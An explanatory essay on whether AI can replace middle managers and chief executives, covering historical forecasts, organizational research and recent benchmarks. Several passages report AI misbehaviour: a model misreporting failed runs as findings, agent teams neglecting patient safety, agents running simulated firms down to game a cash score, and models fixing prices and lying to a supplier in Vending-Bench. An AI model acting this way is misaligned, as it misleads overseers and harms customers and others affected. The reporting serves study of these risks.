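In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people to answer customers remotely on flexible schedules, and promised that customers could always reach a person.

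Klarna dropped the idea that customers would need almost no human help, which many accounts treated as the failure of AI customer service. But the company kept the assistant and expanded its use. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Klarna's own workforce had fallen from about 5,500 in 2022 to about 2,900, mostly through attrition.

The problem was hard to see in the early figures. Fast answers and fewer repeat inquiries look like good service, but a customer who gives up also ends the chat quickly and may not come back. Klarna could correct its course because many people can learn to answer questions about payments in a few weeks, and contractors still employed thousands of people who did this work. A firm that let go of experienced claims handlers or engineers might find them much harder to replace.

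### What people still control

At the second stage, people still choose the tasks, write the instructions and set the limits. But they see most of the work only when they review it, and there can be more of it than they can review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. People reviewed more changes than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

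Evidence from code that AI developers publish openly is similar but less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. The review rate was lowest for "fleet operators", a label that suggests people running many agents at once, and fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. These contributors' work was receiving less review even before agents were common, so AI explains at most part of the difference.

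A reviewer may also have to answer for a decision without having the power to change it. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers, including five in banking who had to explain loan refusals to customers even though software approved or refused the loans. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common this is. Doctors in the same study used AI for advice but made the final decisions themselves, so the arrangement depends on the employer's choices as well as the technology.

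Good review also takes skill. In Epoch's test, GPT-6 Astra gave the models in an experiment too small a budget to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported the failures as a finding about the models. On one architecture project in the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A reviewer who had never run an experiment or built a 3D model could easily accept both.

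Automated reviewers do not yet solve this problem. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the index and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. For two newer models, its estimates of the success rate were two to three times too high. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help a firm choose between agents, but not decide whether an agent's work was good enough to send to a client.

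People usually learn to judge work by doing it, and most start in junior jobs. The claims firm's supervisors can spot a bad settlement because they once settled claims. If the firm usually promotes handlers after five years and stops hiring them in 2026, it will begin to run out of new supervisors in about 2031, even if those who stay lose none of their skill.

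## Predictions since 1958 that computers would remove middle managers

For almost as long as businesses have owned computers, forecasters have expected companies to do without most of their middle managers. The best-known forecast is "Management in the 1980s", a 1958 *Harvard Business Review* article by the business professors Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler. They used the then-new term "information technology" for fast computers, mathematical methods for making decisions, and programs that might one day imitate human thinking.

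Leavitt and Whisler predicted that specialists near the top of the company would take over planning from middle managers, as industrial engineers had already taken over the planning of factory work from the workers who did it. Most middle-management jobs would become routine, with rules to settle daily decisions, and would lose pay and status. A few would move up into top management, which would take back many of the decisions it had delegated. Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers*, compare the expected result to an hourglass, with a few senior managers at the top, many clerks and first-line supervisors at the bottom, and very little in between.

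In the claims firm, two or three of the ten directors might join the chief executive's planning staff. The others would either apply rules the planners wrote or leave.

### Simon's argument from comparative advantage

In 1960, Herbert Simon predicted that in "much less than twenty-five years" machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organization (quoted in Langlois 2002, *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*). He thought that whether organizations used computers in place of people would still depend on cost, a point that *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) also makes.

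Simon reasoned from comparative advantage, the principle that each worker should do what he or she is relatively best at. Suppose computers match executives in quality but are 100 times faster at making investment decisions and only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances. The firm gains most by giving the investments to the computers and the grievances to the executives, even though the computers are faster at both. Simon also expected firms to need less supervision as machines took over routine work.

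Langlois thinks Simon's account of how people and computers would divide the work held up well over the next 40 years, though Simon was far too optimistic about when computers would match human problem-solving. Simon's argument also assumes that computing is scarce, as it was in 1960. A firm that can cheaply run a second copy of its software can use one copy for investments and the other for grievances, so it has a reason to keep the executives only if they cost less or do the job better.

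### What happened in the 1960s

The first studies gave some support to Leavitt and Whisler. *The Impact of EDP on Management Organization and Managerial Work* (Myers, 1965) describes a manufacturer of consumer durables that began to computerize stock control at its 25 spare parts depots in 1960. The depots sent about 80,000 cards a day to head office by air. Depot managers had previously learned stock levels from local clerks. Now they waited at least five working days for the information on the cards, and the division's manager at head office saw it first.

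The company eliminated 25 supervisory jobs in the depots and added three at head office. The change and a later centralization of accounting together cut field staff by 460 and increased head office staff by 210. Depot managers lost some independence, but they stopped worrying that other depots were reporting inflated results.

A second study that Myers describes, based on interviews at eight large companies, found no clear trend towards centralization. At one bank, a senior official no longer had to review investment decisions because the analysts could get the data they needed from the computer. At another company, the president telephoned a foreman about a variation in performance that appeared in a daily computer report. Faster access to information strengthened junior staff at the bank and the president at the other company.

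Leavitt revisited his forecast in about 1966 in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*, where he and Klahr conceded that "middle line managers have not been swept away". Companies were more clearly centralizing information than decisions, since people at every level could consult the central files and still make as many decisions as before. Klahr and Leavitt still expected larger effects from the next generation of software, and noted that the forecast was for the 1980s.

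"Very few predictions have been disproven so fast and so completely," the management writer Peter Drucker wrote in *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, a chapter from the 1970s. According to Drucker, middle management began to boom just as experts were announcing its end, and the boom continued for 20 years.

### Drucker's forecast of 1988

Drucker (1988), in *The Coming of the New Organization*, similarly predicted that in 20 years the typical large business would have fewer than half as many levels of management and at most a third as many managers. He argued that whole layers neither made decisions nor led anyone, and served mainly as "relays" for information. When a large American defense contractor asked what information its top managers needed and where it came from, it found that perhaps six of its 14 layers existed only because nobody had asked those questions before.

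A cut of that size would leave the claims firm with 37 managers instead of 111, counting the chief executive. If it removed the directors and had 36 supervisors report directly to the chief executive, each supervisor would manage about 28 workers.

Drucker believed such spans were workable because they had worked before. In British India, a civil service of at most 1,000 members had no middle management, and each provincial political secretary had at least 100 district officers reporting to him. Each officer spent a day every month writing a report on what he had expected, what had happened and what he planned next, and the secretary replied in detail. But the officers had only four main tasks, all clearly defined, and the example leaves out the much larger Indian staff who worked under them.

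Drucker's other example was the symphony orchestra, in which a few hundred musicians can follow one conductor because they all have the same score. He admitted that a business has to write its score while it plays, and he wanted clear goals and regular feedback to replace the score. But someone has to revise those goals when a competitor cuts its prices, and in a large firm middle managers do much of that work.

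### Sixteen conflicting studies

By the early 1990s, Pinsonneault and Kraemer had 16 studies to review. Seven pointed to fewer middle managers and nine to more, but only eight of the 16 directly examined the number of middle managers or layers of management.

Some studies found a decrease. Whisler, one of the two forecasters of 1958, ran a study based on interviews at 19 insurance companies, which found that computers had reduced the number of management levels and moved decisions upwards. Another study used data on the whole American economy from 1975 to 1985 and found that industries investing more in information technology came to employ fewer managers and more sales workers, with a delay of up to five years.

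By contrast, a shoe manufacturer that computerized its merchandising and production planning cut its clerical staff by 17% and increased its managerial staff by more than 22%. The departments in the study included data processing, which would naturally grow when a company bought computers. But studies of 254 state and local governments, 110 manufacturers in New Jersey and 38 small manufacturers also linked computers to more levels of hierarchy.

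Pinsonneault and Kraemer thought the evidence for an increase was stronger, because the studies that found one were more systematic and covered more sectors. They still did not choose a side. Most of the researchers had not defined "middle manager" clearly, so one study might count first-line supervisors while another counted people just below the executives.

They proposed that the effect depends on who controls the computers and who makes the firm's other decisions. Top managers who control computing tend to use it to replace middle managers, both to save money and because subordinates can withhold or slant what they report. Middle managers who control it tend to use it to gain staff and expertise, since their pay and status depend on the size of their units. If top managers make all the important decisions, middle managers' work is mostly routine and easy to computerize, but if middle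 managers make difficult decisions themselves, a computer can take over only the simpler parts of their work.

| Who controls computing | Top managers make most other decisions | Middle managers make many other decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Top managers | Large fall in middle managers | Small fall, perhaps only relative to the rest of the firm |
| Middle managers | Small rise | Large rise |

The New Jersey study partly fits this pattern. Decisions tended to be made at lower levels when computers were at a division or plant, and to be centralized when computers were at head office.

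To test the idea, Pinsonneault and Kraemer studied a gas distributor with about 1,400 employees and seven levels of hierarchy. They chose it because its top managers made all the major decisions and it used computers widely, so the effect should have been strong. The number of middle managers did fall. But in 1986 the government deregulated the gas industry, competitors entered the market, and the company's profits dropped until 1990. The company might have cut managers even without computers, and a study of one centralized firm cannot show what happens in decentralized ones. Later in the 1990s, when nearly all of America's 1,000 largest companies said they had downsized, *Middle Management Downsizing* still described the research as inconsistent.

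### Flatter firms with stronger chief executives

Better data showed that large companies were becoming flatter, at least near the top. *The Flattening Firm* (Rajan and Wulf, 2003) used a pay survey that recorded who reported to whom in more than 300 large American firms from 1986 to 1998. The median number of people reporting directly to the chief executive rose from four to seven, and the average from 4.4 to 8.2. The number of positions between the chief executive and the heads of divisions fell by more than 25%. Part of the change came from removing deputies, as the number of firms with a chief operating officer fell by about 20%.

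The firms averaged about 47,500 employees, and their division heads were senior people who ran businesses with their own profits and losses. Most middle managers worked below them, where the study did not count layers. A company could therefore remove a chief operating officer and look flatter in these data while its divisions added supervisors.

It is also unclear how much computers had to do with it. Rajan and Wulf suggested that information technology might let executives oversee more people, but they also suggested two other possible causes, tougher competition and shareholder pressure to cut layers that earlier chief executives had built up. They did not test these explanations against each other.

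Consultants often recommended flattening to move decisions down to people closer to customers. Rajan and Wulf found some signs of this, since division heads who moved closer to the chief executive received higher pay and more often became officers of the firm. But the chief executive was also in direct contact with more of the organization. In a 2012 article, "The Flattened Firm: Not as Advertised", Wulf used further interviews and data on how executives spend their time, and concluded that flattened firms can have more control and decision-making at the top. The 1958 forecast was more accurate about control moving to the top than about the number of middle managers.

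### Why information and communication technology pull in opposite directions

Some of the older studies may have conflicted because they treated computers as one technology. Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen distinguished two kinds of computer technology in a 2014 study of American and European manufacturers. They started from Garicano's model, in which workers pass unusual problems to specialists.

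In that model, a technology that makes answers easier to find lets workers lower in the hierarchy solve more problems themselves. If the claims firm gives its handlers a searchable record of past settlements, they ask fewer questions, and each supervisor can oversee more of them. Decisions move up to supervisors when a technology makes it easier to ask for help. With instant messaging, for example, a handler can send an odd claim to the supervisor in seconds and has less reason to learn how to settle it.

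The data were broadly consistent with this. Plant managers had more autonomy and wider spans of control in firms with enterprise resource planning systems, which bring together data on orders, stock and production. Computer-aided design and manufacturing was similarly associated with more autonomy for production workers. Internal data networks, which make communication easier, were associated with less autonomy for both groups. The results were stronger when the analysis used differences in access to the technologies that firms had not chosen, such as those caused by regulated telephone costs. This makes it less likely that the associations arose simply because decentralized firms bought different software.

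### Official counts of managers

No official American series counts middle managers separately, but the government's monthly household survey counts managers as a whole. Its definitions changed in 1983 and 2003, so the figures below are comparable only within each pair of years.

| Year | Official category | Number | Share of employed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Managers, officials and proprietors, except farm | 7.1 million | 10.7% |
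| 1980 | Managers and administrators, except farm | 10.9 million | 11.2% |
| 1983 | Executive, administrative and managerial | 10.8 million | 10.7% |
| 2000 | Executive, administrative and managerial | 19.8 million | 14.6% |
| 2003 | Management occupations | 14.5 million | 10.5% |
| 2008 | Management occupations | 15.9 million | 10.9% |

These totals make a general collapse in the number of managers unlikely. There were more managers at the end of the period Leavitt and Whisler wrote about than at the start. There were also more in 2008, the year by which Drucker expected a typical large business to have at most a third as many, than in 2003. The totals are a rough test of forecasts about large companies, because the categories include small business owners and, from 1983 to 2000, accountants and similar staff, and because firms may have begun to give the title of manager more freely.

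The totals can also hide large losses. Pinsonneault and Kraemer cite a 1988 estimate that information technology had eliminated about two million middle management jobs in the United States, almost a third of all such jobs. Even if the estimate was right, companies were creating other managerial jobs faster.

### Why so many middle managers remained

Middle managers did more than pass on information, so much of their job remained when computers took over the reporting. In a 1964 study of eight companies, managers spent less time on control after computerization and more on planning, staffing and directing. The overall mix of jobs did not change. A study of 53 state employment agencies described a "cascade" in which automation freed junior managers' time, their superiors delegated some work to them, and the superiors then took on work from the level above.

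Making information easier to produce also created more work. Drucker's own example was capital investment, where a proper appraisal needs at least six analyses, including the expected return, the payback period and the cost of failure. These once took years of clerical labor, but by 1988 anyone with a spreadsheet could do them in a few hours. A firm could analyze far more proposals, and it needed people to choose the assumptions and argue about the results. By Simon's rule, a spreadsheet that produces more information than it takes in adds to the demands on managers' attention.

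Computers also created a new workforce that companies had to manage. *Letting the "Computer Boys" Take Over* (Ensmenger, 2003) reports that the United States had no computer programmers in 1945 and at least 100,000 by 1967, with an immediate need for 50,000 more. Leavitt and Whisler were right that new specialists would take over some planning, but companies found these specialists hard to supervise. The first computer projects had tried to separate senior planners, who designed a calculation, from junior coders, who wrote it out for the machine. The separation broke down because coders often had to go back and redo the mathematics. A company that tries to separate planning from the rest of management may have the same trouble.

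The technology was also less capable than the forecasters expected. According to the historian Thomas Haigh, the comprehensive management information system that companies wanted in the 1960s proved impossible to build. In a 1965 survey that Myers cites, 99% of the large companies that used computers applied them to accounting and only 33% to business forecasting. The technology's limits are the weakest reason to expect the next forecast to be wrong about middle managers, because they depend on what software can do. The other reasons also depend on what software can do, though less directly. Managers could move from reporting to judgment because computers could not make the judgments, and more information created more work for people because only people could interpret it.

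The forecasts continued after Drucker's deadline. Baron (2015), in *Middle Management Vanishing?*, reported business professor Sydney Finkelstein's view that middle management was nearing extinction. In the same year, TriplePundit described iCEO, software that coordinated 23 people around the world to produce a 124-page report on making graphene. Its developers spent a few hours defining the tasks. Over several weeks, the software assigned the work, checked its quality and had freelancers hired, and the developers rarely needed to step in. One of them, Devin Fidler, expected that later versions could substitute for middle managers. But the project had a fixed goal and an end date, while a manager who runs a department for years also has to train people, settle disputes and decide what the department should do next.

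## Handing coordination from middle managers to AI

A middle manager assigns work, passes on information, handles problems that staff cannot solve, evaluates people and develops them. Software can now do some of each part, but it does the first two best. In the claims firm of 1,111 people, the work might divide like this:

| Part of the job | What software can do | What still tends to need a manager |
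|---|---|---|
| Assigning work | Send each claim to a free handler with the right skills | Settle a dispute between two departments that want the same staff |
| Passing information | Track progress, write summaries, chase late replies | Find out what nobody has written down |
| Handling exceptions | Answer questions about policy and past settlements | Make decisions that are costly to reverse |
| Evaluating people | Count claims, errors and complaints | Judge whether a slow handler is careful or idle |
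| Developing people | Comment on drafts, suggest training | Coach a junior handler and argue for a promotion |

Andy Williamson, who runs a training company, told Goldman that a mid-level manager can spend about a third of the week in meetings, mostly to coordinate people. The estimate is rough, but if software took over that third, two managers could do the remaining work of three. Firms may therefore merge management jobs before they eliminate them.

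### Algorithmic management at Uber and Amazon

Uber assigns and evaluates work with almost no line managers. Its app picks a driver for each trip, sets the fare, tracks the car and collects a rating from the passenger. A driver with low ratings can lose access to the app. Uber's staff write the rules and deal with some complaints. Min Kyung Lee and three co-authors introduced the term "algorithmic management" in a 2015 study of Uber and Lyft drivers.

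Amazon's warehouses use both software and human supervisors to manage workers. Handheld scanners show workers which item to fetch or shelve next and record when they stop working. In documents The Verge reported on in 2019, Amazon's lawyers described a system that issued warnings and dismissals for low productivity without a supervisor's input. Amazon said supervisors could override it. One warehouse in Baltimore had dismissed about 300 workers for low productivity in roughly a year.

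A right to override the software may mean little in practice. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court found that staff had played little more than a symbolic role in Uber's removal of several drivers for suspected fraud.

Both companies' systems suit short, similar tasks with results a machine can record. Software can record where and when a trip ends, but how quickly a handler closes a claim doesn't show whether the customer was treated fairly. Uber's drivers also rarely need to coordinate with each other. Office workers coordinate mostly through emails, notes and conversations, which older software could store but not interpret. Language models can read and write these messages, so software can now coordinate far more kinds of work.

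### Why AI could remove layers in Garicano's model

Garicano's model, in which workers pass problems they cannot solve up to managers, explains why a firm might need fewer managers even if AI never manages anyone. The number of workers per manager depends on how often the workers need help and how long the help takes.

In a simple version, workers cannot solve a share *p* of their problems. Each of these takes a manager *h* times as long as a worker spends on a typical problem. The manager's span is then 1/(*p* × *h*). Suppose a claims handler spends 40 minutes on a claim and needs help with one in six, and each of those takes the supervisor 24 minutes. Then *p* is 1/6, *h* is 0.6, and the supervisor can support ten handlers.

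If an AI assistant answers half of the handlers' questions, the span doubles to 20. If it answers three-quarters, the span rises to 40, and the firm needs 25 supervisors instead of 100. The chief executive could manage 25 people directly, so the firm could also remove the directors' layer. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* gives the general rule that a firm that removes a layer but keeps the same number of frontline workers must widen its average span.

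How much AI reduces supervisors' work depends on which claims it can settle. The 1,000 handlers refer about 2,000 hard claims a day, enough to keep 100 supervisors fully occupied. If agents settle only the easy claims, the firm needs fewer handlers, but the 2,000 hard claims still reach the supervisors. So a firm could automate most of its frontline work and still need nearly as many supervisors.

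### The limit on a manager's span

Even good assistants may leave some decisions to the manager. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models this by supposing that each subordinate takes up a share *c* of a manager's time, which limits the span to 1/*c*. AI reduces *c*, but never below a floor *f*. The floor covers consequential decisions that nobody can cheaply test in advance, such as an editor's decision to run a contested story. The formula is

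*c* = *f* + (*c*₀ − *f*)/(1 + *γK*),

where *c*₀ is the share before AI, *K* is the amount of AI the firm uses for coordination, and *γ* is how effectively it saves time. As *K* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the span approaches 1/*f*. If each subordinate needs at least 2% of a manager's time, or 48 minutes in a 40-hour week, no manager can have more than 50.

The floor matters more as AI improves. The claims firm's supervisors start with ten handlers each, so *c*₀ is 10%:

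| Share of the reducible time that AI saves | Span with a 2% floor | Span with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 17 | 20 |
| 90% | 36 | 100 |
| All | 50 | No limit |

For *N* workers and a span of *S*, Farach approximates the number of managers as *N*/(*S* − 1). That gives the claims firm 111 managers at a span of ten and about 20 at a span of 50.

Farach assumes the floor and does not measure it. The paper cites a benchmark in which AI models chose between ways of continuing a piece of software or research work. They were right 62% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but only 21% when it would emerge after much more work. This suggests some judgments are hard for current AI. However, the models did better with training and with advice from earlier attempts, so the floor could fall.

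A firm also partly chooses how much of a supervisor's time each worker needs. If the claims firm lets AI refuse large claims, each handler needs less of that time and the span can rise above 50. A wide span may therefore mean that managers have better tools, or that they decide less. The limit on span applies only to human managers. A firm that could copy an AI manager as often as it liked, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines, would not need wide spans.

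### What résumés reveal about layers

Firms rarely publish full organization charts, so Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, inferred them from the online résumés of seven million employees at more than 3,100 American public companies. They grouped similar job titles, then tracked how people moved between jobs within each firm from 2016 to 2023. If handlers become supervisors much more often than the reverse, supervisors rank higher. If people move between "supervisor" and "team leader" in both directions, the two jobs probably belong to the same layer. An algorithm finds the ranking under which the most moves are promotions, then groups jobs whose order is uncertain.

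The average firm had about ten layers, but this figure depends heavily on the data and method. Another version of the paper, covering 3,454 firms and 18.1 million employees, reports an average of six. The method still produces sensible rankings. At the investment bank Jefferies, for example, it correctly placed analysts below associates, directors and presidents.

Both versions find that firms became flatter after adopting AI. Ewens and Giroud measured adoption mainly by the share of a firm's job advertisements that asked for AI skills, and compared each firm with itself over time. Their estimate implies that a firm that raised this share by ten percentage points would have about 6% fewer layers, or roughly half a layer fewer if it had ten. The estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, partly because hierarchies seldom changed. Only 18% of firms gained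 or lost layers during the period, and three-quarters of the changes were increases.

The comparison also cannot establish that AI caused the flattening. A new chief executive might cut layers and hire AI specialists in the same reorganization, and a firm that advertises for these specialists may want them to build products, not to coordinate staff. The data also end in 2023, before AI agents were common. The Covid-19 pandemic, a shock that firms did not choose, provides somewhat better support for Garicano's model. It brought drug companies harder problems and more demand, and they added about 4% more layers than other firms did, as the model predicts.

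### Less coordination among programmers

AI can also reduce the need for coordination by helping people work alone. GitHub gave free access to Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, to people who maintained highly ranked open-source projects. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) drew on a sample of 50,032 developers and compared those just inside the ranking cutoff with those just outside it. The developers did not know how GitHub calculated the ranking, so the two groups should have been similar in other ways.

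Over two years, free access to Copilot raised coding's share of developers' activity by 5.4 percentage points, or 12.4%. The share spent on project management, such as assigning problems and reviewing other people's code, fell by ten points, or 24.9%. Developers with access also worked with far fewer people. The most likely explanation is that they got answers from Copilot instead of from each other, which fits Garicano's model well. Copilot itself did not assign or review anything in this study.

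The effect is puzzlingly large, because free access raised the share of developers who ever used Copilot by only about six percentage points, too few for those developers alone to lower everyone's average by ten points. Other developers on the same projects also got free access and may have asked fewer questions, which could explain the gap, or the estimate may be too high. The study measured how developers divided their own time, so it does not show that any firm needed fewer managers.

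### Recent cuts and the reasons companies gave

Large companies have been removing managers. Nolan (2025), in *AI is already upending the corporate org chart*, names Amazon, Moderna and McKinsey among them, and The Wealth Advisor's *Corporate America Is Restructuring It's Leadership* reports that Citi cut its management layers from 13 to eight. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The megamanager era*, a new AI engineering division at Meta has 50 employees per manager, about twice what people once considered the practical limit.

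In September 2024 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, citing bureaucracy, told the company to raise the ratio of workers to managers by at least 15% and complained about meetings held to prepare for other meetings. When Amazon cut 14,000 office jobs in October 2025, Jassy attributed the cuts to culture and not, at that point, to AI.

In March 2025, Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey, cut 931 jobs and moved almost 200 managers into non-management roles. Dorsey told staff that the aim was not to replace people with AI. In February 2026 he announced a cut from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000, and this time he attributed the cut to AI tools combined with smaller, flatter teams. Syz Group's *The super employee*, which cites an article by Dorsey and the investor Roelof Botha, argues that companies built their layers of management when information was hard to process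 and slow to move.

Such statements are weak evidence of why companies cut jobs, because investors may welcome a cut more if it sounds like progress in AI. They are better evidence of which jobs executives think they can do without. According to Goldman, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said that when the company cut about 20% of its staff, most of those who lost their jobs were "measurers". He used the term for middle managers, but also for lawyers, finance staff and internal auditors, some of whom were there to catch mistakes.

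Young companies can start with few managers instead of dismissing existing ones. *AI-Native Firms* examined start-ups funded between 2020 and 2024. Those built around AI were 25% smaller than others of the same age and industry, and their managers' share of staff was about 15% lower. Their valuations were similar. These firms may still add managers as they grow.

### When AI agents coordinate other agents

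If agents do the frontline work, another agent can assign it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with one manager agent and eight coding agents, all running on the same Anthropic model. The manager divided a software project into eight parts and gave one to each coder. The researchers compared the team's program with one that a single agent wrote.

In one project the program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Even a perfect program that caught 95% would cost about $1,445 per patient, so the project tested how the agents would balance safety against money.

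Teams put much less weight on safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. On a second project, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A firm therefore cannot predict how a team will behave by testing the model alone or by testing the team on a different task.

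Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to try to fix it once they noticed. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The evidence was weaker for the recommender, where the same differences consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

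Several familiar management methods did not reliably help:

- Reviews by other coders, by dedicated reviewers or by the manager did not close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.
- A group chat helped some models with the sepsis project, but not consistently.
- Telling every coder to take responsibility for safety was unreliable, and so was telling coders to report concerns to the manager.

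The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work, and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. The lead made it more likely that someone would test the program and fix it, while the specification seems to have made each coder more cautious. A similar arrangement worked best on consulting proposals, where an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command had authority over the team.

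The study covers only Anthropic's models, and it treats the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the right one. But it identifies a part of management that is easy to lose when software takes over assigning work. A human department head is usually responsible for the department's overall results, including problems that fall between two people's jobs. A firm run by agents would have to give an agent or a person that responsibility, along with the power to change the other agents' work.

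### What executives no longer hear

Bret Greenstein, an executive at the consulting firm West Monroe, told Goldman that AI lets chief executives learn things as fast as anyone on the team, so they no longer need a "translator". This is true of what the company records, but a supervisor also hears things that people may say in a corridor and never type, such as that two handlers are about to resign, or that a new rule has led staff to reject claims they think are fair. In a survey that Lichtenberg cites, one in three human resources leaders said that restructuring driven by AI had caused their organization to lose knowledge that the remaining staff could not replace.

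Some of this knowledge comes from handling exceptions. When ten handlers ask a supervisor about the same garage in one week, the supervisor suspects fraud. If they ask an AI assistant instead, each may get a good answer, but no person sees the pattern unless someone has set up the system to report it.

Human managers may hide bad news or exaggerate their results, but a chief executive can hear from many of them. Suppose each of ten directors has only a 30% chance of telling the chief executive about a serious problem, and they speak up independently. The chief executive will hear about it from at least one of them 97% of the time. A single AI system that reports 90% of serious problems is much more reliable than any one director, but less reliable than all ten together. Asking the AI ten times won't help much if it misses the same problem each time.

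Real directors are less independent than this, because they attend the same meetings and may fear the same boss. The chief executive can also bypass the AI by reading a sample of claims or talking to handlers. That works while people still do the frontline work. If AI agents do that work too, the chief executive can check the AI's summary only against records, and other AI systems will have written most of them.

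## Tests of AI in the chief executive's role

An AI that coordinates work in place of middle managers still gets its goals from a chief executive. The chief executive's job is harder to test because the results of a decision can take years to arrive. If the claims firm's chief executive decides to start settling flood claims, the firm has to hire surveyors and sign contracts now, but it may learn only after several wet winters whether it charged enough. The chief executive also can't see what competitors are planning or how much clients would pay, and has to choose between growing, treating claimants generously and returning money to shareholders. Simulations can reproduce the delays and the hidden information, but they usually fix the goal in advance.

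### CEO-Bench

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tests AI agents by having them run a simulated software company called NovaMind for 500 days. The Princeton researchers released the test in June 2026 and revised it in July. NovaMind starts with no customers and $1 million. The score is the company's cash on the last day, and the simulation ends early if the company goes bankrupt.

The agent has 34 tools. It sets prices and usage limits, buys advertising and server capacity, funds research and customer support, negotiates with large customers, and posts on simulated social media. It can also write programs to search a database of 19 tables on subjects such as subscriptions, payments and support tickets. At the start of each simulated week, the test clears the agent's history except for its instructions and a memory file it can edit, so an agent that keeps poor notes loses track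 of its strategy.

The simulator contains 26 customer groups, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research. Customers subscribe if the product is better than the minimum they would accept at its price. The agent never sees these minimums, how satisfied customers are, or when competitors will improve their products. It has to infer them from cancellations, complaints and sales. Many costs are immediate, while the benefits of research may take weeks to appear. Competitors catch up faster with broad improvements than with those aimed at one customer group.

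Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times. These are some of the results:

| Who ran the company | Bankruptcies in three runs | Final cash in the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | $365,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $33,000 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | Bankrupt by day 59 |
| Simple rule-based program | Not reported | $15.8 million |

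Only the top three models ever finished with more than the $1 million they started with. Nine others survived at least once but ended with less, and four went bankrupt every time. Ranking models by their best run also overstates how well erratic models perform. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two companies failed at around day 190, and a real board couldn't pick the best of three attempts by the same chief executive.

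The rule-based program, which used no AI, beat every model. It kept prices fixed, concentrated its advertising and product development on a few customer groups, and adjusted server capacity to recent use. But Chen and colleagues tried many versions of these rules in the simulator and reported the best one, whereas each agent had to learn about the market while spending its only million dollars. The result shows that the models failed to find or keep to a simple, steady strategy that was available to them, but simple rules might not beat AI in a market nobody had studied first.

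The stronger models were better at finding hidden information. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 put a larger share of their advertising money into the most effective channel for each customer group than random guessing would have, while three weak models put in a smaller share. The two Claude models also forecast their cash four weeks ahead much more accurately in the early weeks. They wrote more contingency plans, although Chen and colleagues measured this crudely, by counting how often the word "if" appeared in the models' notes. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development budget on improvements for particular customer groups, compared with 51% for Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20. With so few models compared, it is hard to say which of these habits produced the profits.

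Scoring only the final cash encourages agents to run the company down. Opus 4.8 built a large customer base and then let it fall to zero partway through the simulation, and GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420. Fable 5 still had paying customers in the final week. The score doesn't reflect whether a company still has customers, which would matter a great deal to its owner.

When the researchers cut the simulation to 50 days, no model tested finished with more than it started with, so the long horizon was not the only difficulty. Removing the competitor made the task much easier for the one model they tried this on. The software around the model also mattered, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did worse inside their developers' own coding tools. All the main results come from one random seed, so they describe only one simulated market. They also don't include newer models such as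 Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Vending-Bench 2 and YC-Bench

Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the AI safety company Andon Labs, sets a simpler task. An agent runs one vending machine for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices, and dealing with late deliveries and dishonest suppliers. Its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a competitive version with three machines on the same street, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Competition lowers earnings, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

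The three models in that version began coordinating prices by email once they learned they would be competing. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. The model also lied to a supplier about having a lower quote from a competitor. Human executives can go to prison for fixing prices, but a cartel is a good strategy in a simulation that scores only money. Agents in Vending-Bench have also been instructed to do whatever it takes to maximize their balance.

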